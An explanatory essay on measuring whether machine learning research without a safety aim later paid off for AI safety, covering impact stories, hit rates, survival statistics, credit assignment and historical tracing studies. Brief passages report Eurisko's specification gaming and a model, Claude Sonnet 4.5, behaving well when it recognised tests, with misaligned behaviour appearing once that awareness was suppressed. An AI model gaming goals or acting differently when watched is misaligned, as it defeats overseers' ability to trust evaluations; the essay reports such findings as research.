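# Judging when machine learning research has failed to pay off for AI safety

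## The question and the terms needed to ask it

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, either because someone misuses them or because the systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Researchers test models for dangerous behaviour, build monitors that watch models at work, and examine the computations inside models, which is called interpretability. Much of the work concerns alignment, the effort to make a system's behaviour match what people want from it. People disagree about how much alignment work remains. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that one researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quit a safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Transformer's own view is that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. People who disagree about which problems remain will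 also disagree about which past results helped.

Some of the work that AI safety relies on was done by people who were not working on safety. In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a program called Eurisko in the US championship of Traveller TCS, a game in which players design starship fleets and pit them against each other. Lenat had built Eurisko to study how a program could discover useful rules of thumb by itself. It exploited a loophole in the rules and won, then won again in 1982. Safety researchers now cite it as an early case of specification gaming, in which a system meets its goal as literally stated but defeats the purpose behind it.

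Lenat's project was undirected research, which people do to understand or improve something in general, without aiming at the application later credited to it. Here the term means machine learning research (work on programs that learn from data) done without a safety aim. Directed research starts from a stated problem, which here is how to make AI systems safer. Both terms describe what the researchers were trying to do, regardless of the results.

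More stories like Eurisko's are easy to find, but counting the similar projects that never helped anyone working on safety is much harder. An argument about how researchers should choose their work depends on that count.

### The argument over impact stories

Safety researchers often have to explain in advance how a project will reduce risk. The field calls this explanation a theory of change; a plainer term is "impact story". The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) gives a typical one in its entry for pragmatic interpretability, an agenda with an estimated 30 to 60 full-time researchers. According to this story, people with interpretability skills will apply them to concrete problems and therefore quickly produce tools that detect, for example, a model's hidden goals.

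Some researchers object to the demand itself. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in a comment on Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it is nearly impossible to give a theory of change beforehand for the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories, and a rule that accepted only plans with expected benefits within ten years would have served them badly. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a page by a Stanford researcher, makes a milder case from experience. Natural language generation used to be a niche topic and now practically defines AI. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, went from deeply unfashionable to the hottest subject in the field in 2022. Having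 lived through such reversals, the researcher hesitates to dismiss whole areas and worries about steering people away from topics that turn out to matter.

The obvious reply is that nobody counted the failures. Newton and Darwin come to mind because they succeeded, and reinforcement learning makes a good story because it became popular again. These examples don't show how many equally curious people spent their careers on something that led nowhere, or how many unfashionable topics deserved to stay unfashionable. A list of successes would be equally consistent with curiosity leading to useful results one time in three or one time in ten thousand.

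Google DeepMind's interpretability team comes close to giving this reply. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks a network's internal activity into many simpler components, in the hope that each will match a recognisable concept. For months it judged its progress by how accurately the components could reconstruct the original activity, but it now believes it learned little from this about whether the technique would do what it wanted. It learned more from practical tests. For instance, it had predicted that a classifier built on the components would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and mostly it did not. The team cut back the work, even though the components did prove useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs inside a model of whether it can recall facts about a given person or place.

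Research on sparse autoencoders was directed, so this episode is not an example of undirected research failing. It does show how long able people can work without learning whether they are making progress. The team recommends following curiosity for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then looking for a concrete task on which the insight makes a difference. They concede that undirected exploration may produce the rare, very large successes, and that some fraction of the field should pursue it. They also expect the field to do too much of it, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work, but they base this on their judgement of researchers' temperaments rather than on a count.

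Google DeepMind's team also reports evidence on the other side. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour was zero. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The work began when someone wondered what would happen if they pushed the model towards thinking it was in real use. Researchers on another of Lindsey's projects worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they found something of practical interest. However, Lindsey's team has early access to new models, which offer many chances for accidental discoveries, and most researchers who follow their curiosity lack that access.

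In *What just happened?* (August 2026), Ngo makes a more serious charge, that the habit of justifying research by its consequences made safety researchers less rational. The future could unfold in many ways, so a person who wants to do a piece of work can nearly always find a scenario in which it helps. Money, prestige and the wish to matter then determine which scenario the person believes, and colleagues who dislike conflict do not challenge that belief.

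Ngo's examples come mostly from the AI companies. In 2021 a group at OpenAI was building WebGPT, a language model that could browse the internet. As Ngo remembers it, John Schulman, who was working on the project, presented it as alignment work, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several safety-minded researchers joined. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose release drew many billions of dollars into AI development. A commenter who was at OpenAI at the time recalls telling the people involved that the honesty argument was a bad one. By that account, the weakness was visible before anyone knew the outcome.

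Even so, Ngo is inferring motives from memory and from results. Part of his case concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He holds that safety researchers developed it with weak justifications and that it mainly made chatbots more useful. In the discussion, commenters pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field and one of its harshest critics, had welcomed an early paper on the method because the researchers had foreseen that it would break down under too much pressure and had measured how much was too much. Ngo called this surprising, and it moved him somewhat towards thinking that the work had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

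Two people in the same discussion together give the best reply to Ngo. A commenter named Lukas accepts that rationalisation is probably not rare but sees no better alternative to reasoning about consequences. He argues that norms strict enough to stamp out rationalisation would rule out too many good plans. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on supervising AI systems, argues that practical uses are a good way to find out which insights are real, and this check does not depend on anyone's sincerity. He thinks researchers who trust their own sense of what is deep are liable to fall for intellectual fads. Ngo answers that asking only whether something works yields very little information, and that Darwin learned from birds and beetles that others would have thought mundane.

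Marks has the stronger argument about whether to track the results of research. Ngo's evidence counts against theories of change that people write in advance for work they already want to do, but not against checking afterwards who used the work, which is possible even for a project that never had a theory of change. A funder could stop asking for theories of change and still record what came of its grants. Ngo is right to distrust retrospective verdicts on whether alignment research made the world safer, because they depend on guesses about what would otherwise have happened. It is much easier to find out whether a safety team used a result.

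### Payoffs and hit rates

A safety payoff is a use of a research result in safety work. Uses differ a great deal in weight, so it helps to grade them. The following scale is this reference's own and not a standard of the field:

- **Cited.** A safety paper refers to the result as an example, as evidence or as background.
- **Used in a safety method or experiment.** Safety researchers build on the result, and their work would have looked different without it.
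- **Used on a deployed model.** A developer applies the result in training, testing or monitoring a model that the public uses. Tests just before release count.

Eurisko reaches the first grade because it serves as a cautionary example. Adjusting a model's internal activity reached the third grade when Anthropic used the technique to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The grades record use, not whether a line of research was good for the world. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has the top grade, but if Ngo is right, it also sped up the race to build more powerful systems. Effects on safety and on capabilities are hard to separate. *Safetywashing*, a study its researchers describe in a comment on *What just happened?*, found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated closely with models' general capabilities.

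A hit rate is the share of research lines in a defined group that reach a stated grade of payoff by a stated date:

hit rate = (lines in the group that reached the grade by the date) ÷ (all lines in the group)

Someone who says that most machine learning research never helps safety hasn't specified what counts as helping or by when. The claim could be true if helping means being used on deployed models within five years, but false if being cited within thirty years is enough.

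A counter-case is a line of research that someone offers as an example of work that did not pay off for safety. Ngo mentions a possible one in passing. Around 2018, a team at DeepMind was building a huge virtual world called Gaia, in which artificial agents were meant to become intelligent by reliving parts of evolution, such as hunting and eating each other. Ngo does not think anything ever came of it. His account is suggestive but weak evidence, because one former colleague's impression cannot rule out that some part of the project turned up later under another name. Like a sound success story, a sound counter-case must give a named result, a grade, and a date by which someone checked whether the result had reached that grade.

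### Two groups that people confuse

People arguing about failure tend to switch between two groups of research. One is all undirected machine learning research, which includes hundreds of thousands of papers from the 2010s alone. Most of their authors didn't consider safety, and nobody else expected the papers to help with it. The other, far smaller group is the undirected research that someone, whether a funder, a safety researcher or the author, expected to help.

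A low hit rate in the large group is almost no evidence of the hit rate in the small one. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 100,000 undirected lines of research and that someone expected 1,000 of them to be useful for safety. If 50 of those 1,000 reach the second grade, along with 100 of the remaining 99,000, the hit rate is 5% in the small group and 0.15% overall. The overall rate would still have been only 1.1% if all 1,000 had succeeded, and 0.1% if none had.

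The inference also fails in the other direction. If none of the 1,000 lines of research expected to pay off had done so, there would still be the 100 successes that nobody foresaw, which are the kind that defenders of curiosity have in mind. A poor result among the expected lines counts against the people who made the predictions. To test whether foresight is worth anything, we have to compare the success rate of the expected lines with that of the rest, which in the invented case are 5% and about 0.1%. A gap that large would be a good reason to ask researchers what they expect their work to do. If there were no gap, Ngo's complaint about impact stories would look much stronger.

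For all this, the expectation must be recorded before the outcome is known. Ngo praises research on grokking, in which a network can memorise its training examples and then, much later in training, abruptly learn the general rule behind them, as work that came from curiosity. But he wrote this in 2026, several years after interpretability researchers had taken up the phenomenon, so his praise cannot show that anyone expected it to be useful. If endorsements made in hindsight decided who belonged to the small group, the group would be filled with successes and its hit rate would be meaningless.

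Even with the groups kept apart, four problems make successes and failures hard to count. Research can take decades to pay off, so anyone counting today will score as failures some lines of research that have yet to succeed. Researchers also sometimes salvage a failed idea by taking it up in changed form, and it is then unclear whether the original line failed. A negative result, meaning a finding that a method does not work or cannot work under stated conditions, may spare safety researchers a dead end and so count as a payoff. Survivorship bias, the error of judging a group by the members that succeeded and so stayed visible, inflates any success rate estimated from remembered examples.

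## How the rules of scoring change the hit rate

The following examples use simple arithmetic to show how much each of these problems can change a hit rate. The numbers are invented unless a source is cited. "Payoff" here means the second grade of payoff, which is use in a safety method or experiment.

### Delay

Let h stand for the eventual hit rate, the share of lines that will ever pay off, and F(t) for the fraction of those payoffs that arrive within t years of publication. Then

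observed hit rate at age t = h × F(t)

Suppose 20 of 100 lines of research will eventually pay off, and the delays follow an exponential distribution averaging 10 years. A line that will pay off then has the same chance of doing so in the coming year however long it has already waited, and the fraction of eventual payoffs that have arrived after t years is F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/10). Someone who counts after 5 years finds about 8 payoffs. The count rises to about 13 after 10 years, 17 after 20, and 19 of the 20 after 30.

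Working backwards from the count to h is much harder, because very different eventual rates produce the same early record. Here are three invented groups of 100 lines:

| Group | Payoffs after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 lines pay off, average delay 10 years | 8 | 13 | 17 |
| All 100 pay off, average delay 60 years | 8 | 15 | 28 |
| 8 lines pay off, all within 5 years | 8 | 8 | 8 |

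One group's eventual hit rate is five times the other's, but after 5 years nobody could tell the groups apart. After 10 years, the difference between 13 and 15 could still easily be due to chance.

Medical statisticians have long faced this problem with patients whose disease may or may not return. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the share of patients who have relapsed by time t as p × F₀(t), where p is the share who are not cured and F₀ describes how long those patients take to relapse. With payoffs in place of relapses, this is the equation above. To estimate p, researchers must follow patients past the latest time at which an uncured patient would relapse. If the study stops sooner, researchers cannot tell whether a patient who is well at the last visit is cured or will relapse later. Similarly, a paper that no safety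 researcher has used yet may never be used, or may be used later.

If delays follow an exponential distribution, some relapses may come after any cutoff, so a study must accept missing a small share of them. In *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time in cure models*, Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026) calculate how long a study must run before the share of susceptible patients still to relapse falls below a chosen tolerance. For exponential delays, this is the average delay times ln(1/tolerance). With a tolerance of 5%, that means waiting 30 years if delays average 10 years and 180 years if they average 60. The calculation requires already knowing roughly how the delays are distributed. There is also no standard correction for stopping early. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a study of six cancer trials, each analysed at two follow-up times,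 in which the early estimates of average survival sometimes differed meaningfully from the later ones, in an unpredictable direction.

Machine learning is especially prone to this problem because so much of the research is new. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) studied 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Half of the papers appeared in 2024 or 2025. If each paper had a 20% chance of eventually paying off, again after an average of 10 years, someone counting at the end of 2025 would find a hit rate of about 4%. Ordinary citation counts have the same problem. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) gives lack of time as one possible explanation for a fall in citations to papers published after 2020.

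In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) examined the citation histories of 22 million papers to find those that went unnoticed for years and then became popular. They found no natural boundary between these papers and ordinary ones, and many of the delayed papers became influential more than 50 years after publication. One of the most extreme cases is a 1927 paper by the statistician Edwin Wilson on the margin of error for a proportion, whose citations began to rise sharply around 1999. Silva and Oduro use Wilson's method to put margins of error on their counts of AI safety papers.

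Most papers do not become late bloomers. Nearly 90% of those that Ke and colleagues studied had already dropped sharply from their peak in yearly citations. But among the 1,000 most extreme late bloomers, about 80% drew at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. When safety researchers use work done for other reasons, they often cross a similar boundary, so the delay may be longer than for citations within a field.

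### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

In a real collection, some lines of research have had 20 years to pay off and others only two. Statisticians call it censoring when observation stops before an outcome has had time to occur. Counting every young line without a payoff as a failure makes the hit rate too low, and leaving those lines out makes it too high.

The usual remedy dates from 1958, when Kaplan and Meier's *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* showed how to count each item for exactly as long as it was observed. One of their examples estimates the share of items that last two years. In it, 100 items go on test at the start of 1955. Thirty survive the first year, and 15 of those survive the second. Another 1,000 items go on test at the start of 1956, and 250 are still working when the study ends a year later. Dropping those 250 leaves 15 survivors out of 850, or 1.8%,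 which Kaplan and Meier call absurd. They instead estimate the survival rate for each year separately and multiply the two. Of all 1,100 items, 280 survived the first year, or 25.5%. Half of the 30 items followed into a second year survived it, so the two-year estimate is 12.7%.

The general formula does this at every moment when something happens. If nᵢ lines are under observation and still without a payoff just before time tᵢ, and dᵢ of them pay off at that time, then

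estimated hit rate by time t = 1 − the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all tᵢ up to t

Kaplan and Meier also work through a sample of eight items. If each item is treated as a line of research, each month as a year and each death as a first payoff, then four lines pay off, and observation of the other four stops at 1.0, 2.7, 7.0 and 12.1 years.

| Years since publication | Lines still under observation | Payoffs | Estimated hit rate so far |
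|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 3.1 | 5 | 1 | 30% |
| 5.4 | 4 | 1 | 47.5% |
| 9.2 | 2 | 1 | 74% |

A plain count gives four out of eight, or 50%. The corrected figure is much higher because observation ended early for three of the lines without a payoff. It is also fragile because its last step is based on only two lines.

There is no estimate beyond 12.1 years because observation ended then, so the eventual hit rate could be anything from 74% to 100%. If half of a sample dies on the first day and the rest are alive after 1,000 days, Kaplan and Meier would report that half survive to 1,000 days and make no claim about survival beyond that. Similarly, a funder with 15 years of records can estimate a 15-year hit rate, but the records contain no information about payoffs in year 40.

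When a curve goes flat, the payoffs may not be over. Silva-Resende and colleagues explain that if delays have a long tail, the curve may level off during the study and move again after it. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) adds that judging such a plateau by eye can lead doctors to overestimate the share of patients who are cured. The same mistake in research would exaggerate the share of research lines that never pay off. Statisticians have tried to project past the end of the data, as in *Non-parametric cure rate estimation under insufficient follow-up using extremes* (2018), but such projections depend on how the tail behaves where there is no data.

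Mudunkotuwa and colleagues analyse a leukaemia trial that followed patients for up to 7.3 years and saw no relapses, deaths or other failures for more than a year before follow-up ended. They can take this plateau seriously partly because specialists typically regard five-year survivors of this disease as cured. Nobody knows of a comparable age after which a machine learning paper can no longer become useful for safety.

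The method also requires that old and new items face the same prospects at the same age. Kaplan and Meier give the example of a surgical technique that improved five years before the analysis, so only recent patients benefited. AI safety has changed far more. Silva and Oduro classify 34 papers from 2020 as safety research, against 1,282 from 2025. A machine learning paper from 2005 spent its first 15 years with hardly any safety researchers to use it, while one from 2024 immediately had hundreds of potential users. A single curve would mix these two situations. Kaplan and Meier suggest separating the items by how long each could have been observed and comparing the results. Here that means a separate curve for each period of publication, and the recent curves will be short.

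### What a list of successes leaves out

Suppose someone lists the most important methods in AI safety, traces each to the research it relied on, and finds that 70% of those sources were undirected. Project Hindsight, a US Defense Department study of the research behind its weapons, produced a percentage of this kind. It is the probability that research was undirected given that it succeeded, written P(undirected | success). People choosing what to work on need P(success | undirected), the probability that undirected research succeeds. Bayes' rule connects the two:

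P(success | undirected) = P(undirected | success) × P(success) ÷ P(undirected)

A list of successes gives only the first term on the right. The other two depend on the total amount of research and how much of it was undirected.

Suppose that 95% of all papers were undirected. Undirected work supplied 70% of the sources, so its share of sources divided by its share of papers is 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. Directed work supplied the other 30% of the sources from 5% of the papers, which gives 0.30/0.05, or 6. On average, an undirected paper was therefore about one-eighth as productive as a directed one, even though undirected papers supplied most of the sources.

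The absolute hit rates are unknown. If 1,000 of 100,000 papers were successes, the hit rate would be 0.74% for undirected papers and 6% for directed ones. With only 100 successes, both rates would be ten times lower, and undirected papers could still make up 70% of the sources listed.

The result is very sensitive to the 95%. We can replace that figure with real ones using Silva and Oduro's counts. The table keeps the invented 70% and treats every paper outside their safety category as undirected.

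| Year | Safety papers as a share of all papers | Productivity of an undirected paper relative to a directed one |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.5% | about 1/85 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | about 1/28 |
| 2024 | 4.0% | about 1/10 |
| 2025 | 6.4% | about 1/6 |

The right year to use depends on when the sources appeared. A payoff takes time, so most sources will be older than the methods that use them, which favours the earlier years at the top of the table. The directed share also depends on the definition of directed work, which Silva and Oduro deliberately kept narrow. They centred it on highly capable systems and put robustness and explanation of narrower models in a separate class. Counting that work as directed would increase the directed share and shrink the gap between the two kinds of paper.

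Even a correct ratio is an average over past papers, and the next directed paper may be worth less than that average if the best problems already have many people working on them. Safety researchers also know each other's work, so they tend to use a directed paper sooner than an equally good one from elsewhere. The relevant figure for judging whether the field could have managed without undirected research is the 70%, not the ratio.

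The list may also be skewed towards discoveries that make good stories. If undirected successes were twice as likely as directed ones to get onto the list, correcting for this would lower the ratio from one-eighth to one-sixteenth. Studies can also leave out apparent failures, even when their subject is neglected research. Ke and colleagues' database holds about 35 million papers, but they analysed only those with at least one citation, which removed more than a third.

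### Credit for a salvaged idea

Suppose that in 1995 two groups independently publish nearly the same method for detecting unusual activity inside a neural network. Both versions work badly, and both groups give up. Thirty years later, a safety team reads both papers, changes the method and builds a working monitor. Either paper alone would have given the team the idea, but the monitor would not exist without the team.

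There are several defensible ways to divide the credit:

| Rule | First 1995 paper | Second 1995 paper | Safety team | Share going to undirected work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Equal fractions | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 67% |
| Counterfactual credit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 33% |

Full credit gives every contributor the whole payoff, so one monitor counts as three successes. Equal fractions avoid the triple counting but assume that everyone contributed equally. Counterfactual credit is whatever the world would have lost without a given contribution. Under this rule, neither 1995 paper gets any credit, because without one the team would still have had the other, even though the monitor would not exist if both were missing.

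The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, deals with this overlap by averaging each contribution's credit over all six orders in which the three could arrive. In each order, the credit goes to the contribution that completes the set needed for the monitor. The first 1995 paper does so in only one order, when it arrives after the safety team's work and before the other paper. The table shows the resulting fractions.

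Real counterfactuals are rarely so clear. If only one group had published in 1995, the safety team might have thought of the idea without the paper. If there was a 60% chance of that happening by the scoring date, the old paper would be credited with 0.4 of a payoff. If the team would certainly have had the idea, but three years later, the paper's contribution is that the monitor was used three years earlier. Nobody observes the probability or the delay, and supporters and critics of the original research will estimate them differently.

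The hit rate as defined earlier uses full credit, since each line either reaches a grade or does not. This is fine as long as nobody treats the total number of hits as the number of useful safety methods. It also requires a limit on how far back to look, because otherwise calculus would get credit for every monitor ever built. Comparing the total output of directed and undirected research requires dividing credit into fractions that add up to one. Counterfactual credit is the right kind to use when deciding what to fund, but it is the hardest to measure. The practical course is to record who used which result and how, so that others can apply a different rule.

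### What a negative result is worth

Whether a failed method counts as a payoff depends on what people did after learning that it had failed. Decision theorists define the value of information as the improvement it brings to a choice:

value of a result = expected payoff of the best choice with the result − expected payoff of the best choice without it

Suppose a safety team can spend a year on one of two methods. Method A has a 40% chance of working and is worth 10 units if it does. Method B is certain to yield 3. Without further information, the team picks A, which has an expected value of 4. Suppose instead that another group will first publish a reliable test of A. If A works, the team uses it and gets 10. If A doesn't work, it uses B and gets 3. The expected value is then 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8, so the test is worth 1.8 units.

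All of that value comes from the possibility of a negative result, which would save the team from wasting a year on A. A positive result would not change the team's plans. If A had only a 20% chance of working, the team would choose B by default, and the test would be valuable only because a positive result could change that choice.

A negative result can also be wrong. Suppose the test reports failure in a quarter of the cases in which A works. The team should still trust a report of failure, because A then has only a one-in-seven chance of working, but the team will sometimes abandon a good method. This reduces the value of the test from 1.8 units to 1.1. The value is zero if nobody reads the paper, and could be five times as high if five teams were about to try A.

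A negative result should count as a hit when someone can name a decision that it improved. Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders meet half of this standard, since the team cut back the work afterwards. Whether that decision was an improvement depends on what the researchers did with the time they saved. Suppose that 20 of 100 lines of research produced a method that safety researchers use, and that 5 of the other 80 steered someone away from a mistake. Counting those 5 raises the hit rate from 20% to 25%. If the scorer gave credit for any research that someone might have learned from, no research could fail and the hit rate would always be 100%.

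### Papers, methods and fields

A line of research can be a single paper, a method that many papers develop, or a whole field. If a field has ten methods with 100 papers on each, and safety researchers use 12 papers from three of the methods, the hit rate is 1.2% for papers, 30% for methods and 100% for fields.

Larger units, such as fields rather than papers, nearly always score better because they have more chances to pay off. If each paper independently has probability q of paying off, the probability that at least one of n papers does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1%, a method with 100 papers has a 63% chance of at least one payoff. It is therefore easy to make an unfair comparison by accident, as when a defender of curiosity-driven research counts successful fields while a critic counts unused papers.

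Papers on the same topic are not really independent. Ke and colleagues found that late-blooming physics papers were concentrated in a fairly small number of topics, and that papers on the same topic had very similar citation histories. When safety researchers take up a topic, they may start using a dozen papers on it at once. Those dozen hits provide little more evidence than a single hit would about how often topics prove useful.

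The right unit for a hit rate is whatever the person using it has to choose. A student choosing a thesis subject needs the hit rate for methods, and a foundation that pays for three-year projects needs the rate for projects. Few people need the rate for whole fields, and there are too few fields to estimate it well.

Small numbers cause trouble at every level. Suppose someone checks ten randomly chosen methods and finds no payoffs. The data still allow a substantial hit rate, because a true rate of 26% would produce ten misses in a row about one time in twenty. In general, zero hits in n independent cases rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, any rate above

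1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large

With 20 cases the limit is 14%, and with 100 it is 3%. These limits apply only to the rate so far. If the ten methods are all five years old and payoffs take 10 years on average, only 39% of the eventual payoffs would have arrived. The limit on the eventual rate would then rise from 26% to about 66%.

Silva and Oduro found that none of the 2,182 papers they classified as safety research names Black or African-diaspora communities in its title or abstract, which puts the upper limit on the share of such papers at 0.18%. Their search may have missed some, however. They did not read the full papers, and when one of them checked cases on which two language models disagreed, all four mistakes on this point were papers that the main model had missed.

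None of these limits apply when a critic picks cases because they failed. Ten such cases prove that failure happens, but a critic could find ten whether the hit rate was 1% or 90%.

### Rare payoffs of great value

A hit rate counts all payoffs above the chosen grade equally. The expected value of a line of research is its hit rate multiplied by the average value of a hit, so the two measures can rank research in opposite orders. Suppose one funder backs 100 lines that each have a 50% chance of a payoff worth 1 unit, and another backs 100 lines that each have a 1% chance of a payoff worth 200. The second funder has a much lower hit rate but a higher expected total, 200 units compared with 50. It also has a 37% chance of getting no payoff at all, in which case anyone judging by results would think it had chosen badly.

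Very unequal outcomes are normal in science. Citations roughly follow a power law, in which a few papers receive an enormous share. Ke and colleagues fitted a power law with an exponent of 2.35 to the upper range of their measure of delayed recognition in physics. If safety payoffs followed the same law, which is purely an assumption, the top 1% would account for about 30% of the total value, and the mean payoff would be more than twice the median. A small sample would usually miss the largest payoffs and so make the research look less valuable than it was.

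If payoffs are rare but huge, the failure of most of a programme's projects is not enough reason to close it. But someone who believes in such payoffs can explain away almost any run of failures, unless they name a probability that can be tested. If one line of research in 100 pays off, 300 independent lines have a 95% chance of producing at least one payoff. If all the lines are only five years old and payoffs are delayed by 10 years on average, the same chance requires about 760 lines. If the probability is one in 10,000, it requires about 30,000 lines even with no delay. That is far more than most funders ever support, so the claim could be tested only by pooling many funders' records.

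## Studies that trace successes back to their sources

One way to find out whether undirected research pays off is backward tracing, which means picking things that work and tracing where they came from. Governments and medical researchers have used it since the 1960s, mostly in arguments about how much public money should go to basic research, which is roughly research that seeks understanding rather than a use. Four such studies gave very different answers. One estimated that undirected science made up 0.3% of the work behind the successes it studied, and another put a similar category at about 70%.

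### Project Hindsight

Between 1945 and 1963 the US Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on research in science and technology, and Congress began to ask what the money had bought. The department responded with *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969). It covers 20 weapons and other military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, two naval mines, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite.

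Teams of military and civilian scientists and engineers compared each system with the one it replaced and looked for science or technology that the older one did not use. They asked the people who had supplied each new feature where the idea came from, then asked the source those people named, and so on until they reached the originator. The teams documented 710 "events", which were fairly short pieces of work in which someone had a new idea and tested whether it was feasible. Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed the project and wrote the report, estimated that a more exhaustive search might have found two or three times as many.

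Technology, such as a better steel or a new way of making a component, made up 91% of the events. Science made up the other 9%, or about 64 events, and in nearly all the scientist was responding to a practical problem. Undirected science accounted for 0.3% of the total, or about two events.

Isenson found only two cases in which recent science had shown engineers a fundamentally different way of doing something. One was solid-state electronics, including the transistor, and the other was the thermal battery. More often, scientists explained a technique that engineers were already using without fully understanding it. For example, noisy torpedo propellers led to research on cavitation, the formation of bubbles in fast-moving water, and engineers used the results to design quieter propellers.

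These proportions were fairly stable. Two teams separately studied the Mark 46 torpedo and found essentially the same mix of funders, organisations and costs, although one investigated almost 40% more events than the other. The mix also changed little as the collection grew from 100 events to 710. But all the teams followed the same rules, so any bias in the rules would have affected every count. The counts also depended on people's memories and files. The team studying Minuteman II noticed that companies, which hoped for more contracts, answered its requests more readily than government laboratories or universities did, so some university work probably went unrecorded.

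### TRACES

The department released an interim report in 1966. Its findings were awkward for the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that mainly funds basic research, and the foundation commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). Researchers at the IIT Research Institute in Chicago worked closely with the foundation's staff on it.

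They traced five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (ceramic materials used for memory in early computers) and matrix isolation (a way of trapping reactive molecules in a frozen solid to study them). They sorted the events behind these innovations into three classes. Non-mission research was done to gain knowledge without special regard for its application, mission-oriented research was done to gain information for a specific application, and development was the work of turning the results into a product or process.

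The National Science Foundation concluded that all five innovations had their origins in non-mission research. About 70% of the events traced were non-mission research, and the non-mission events were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The history of ferrites, for example, starts with crystal chemistry in 1895, runs through ceramics, telecommunications and the theory of magnetism, and ends in the early 1950s with their first commercial use, in computers.

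### Two studies of medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a similar study of medicine in *Science* in 1976. They began with ten advances in the treatment of heart and lung disease that physicians had rated the most important. With the help of specialists, they selected 529 articles they judged essential to those advances. By their count, 62% of these articles reported basic research, and 41% had no clinical purpose at the time.

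Supporters of basic research often relied on these figures. In Britain, the research councils' spending on basic research rose from £444 million in 1991/92 to £769 million in 1998/99, which raised its share of civil research and development from 42% to 61%. Grant, Green and Mason (2003) report this shift in *From Bedside to Bench* but think it would be hard to hold Comroe and Dripps directly responsible for it.

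Richard Smith had argued in a 1987 paper that Comroe and Dripps's study was itself unscientific, and had called for bigger and better ones. Grant and colleagues responded by trying to repeat the study for a different branch of medicine, the intensive care of newborn babies. They concluded that the original study, as reported, was not repeatable, reliable or valid.

They then devised another method, starting with a Delphi survey, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and see a summary of the group's replies between rounds, to choose the five most important advances in newborn care. They used publication databases and statistical analysis to describe the research behind each advance, instead of asking specialists to name key articles. After a time lag of about 17 years, between 2% and 21% of the underlying research was basic. They warned that the method had significant limitations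 and that readers should not make too much of the result.

| Study | Successes traced | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 20 weapons and pieces of military equipment | 710 events | 9% science, including 0.3% undirected science |
| TRACES | 5 civilian innovations | Research and development events | About 70% non-mission research |
| Comroe and Dripps | 10 advances in heart and lung medicine | 529 key articles | 62% basic research |
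| Grant and colleagues | 5 advances in newborn intensive care | Publications in databases | 2% to 21% basic research |

### How far back to look

Critics of Hindsight immediately complained that its time horizon was too short. Its teams generally traced technology back only to the period when the previous weapon was developed, usually after 1945, though they accepted a few scientific events from as early as 1935. The TRACES researchers went back to the 1850s.

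Isenson conceded much of this. Directed science took a median of nine years to reach the design of a weapon, while undirected science could take 20 years or more, so much of the undirected work would have fallen outside the period studied. He thought undirected research had been immensely valuable over 50 years or more. He wrote that if the teams had counted every use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law, the total would have far exceeded the number of recent events. He therefore warned readers not to draw conclusions from Hindsight about the long-term value of undirected research.

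The dates in TRACES allow a rough test of how much the horizon matters. Twenty years before the innovation, 70% of the non-mission events had already happened, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Of every 100 events, 70 were non-mission, and a 20-year limit would have kept 21 of those. It would also have kept between 19 and 30 of the other 30, assuming that development came no earlier than mission-oriented research. The non-mission share would have fallen from 70% to between 41% and 53%. That is a big drop, but the remaining share is still several times Hindsight's 9% for all science, directed and undirected together, so the starting date alone cannot explain the disagreement.

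The two studies also stopped counting events at different points. The TRACES researchers stopped at the innovation, but the Hindsight teams continued into the weapon's development. About 60% of the events they found for Minuteman II, and 41% of those for the Lance missile, came after development had begun. Engineers at that stage are mostly solving problems with the design in front of them, so including these events lowers science's share of the total.

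A possible defence of the 20-year limit is that Hindsight's events were rarer near the start of the period. If much of the relevant science came just before the period, one might expect events to be more common near its start.

This defence is weak because the teams searched for things the previous weapon lacked, which were bound to be mostly recent, and because people forget older work.

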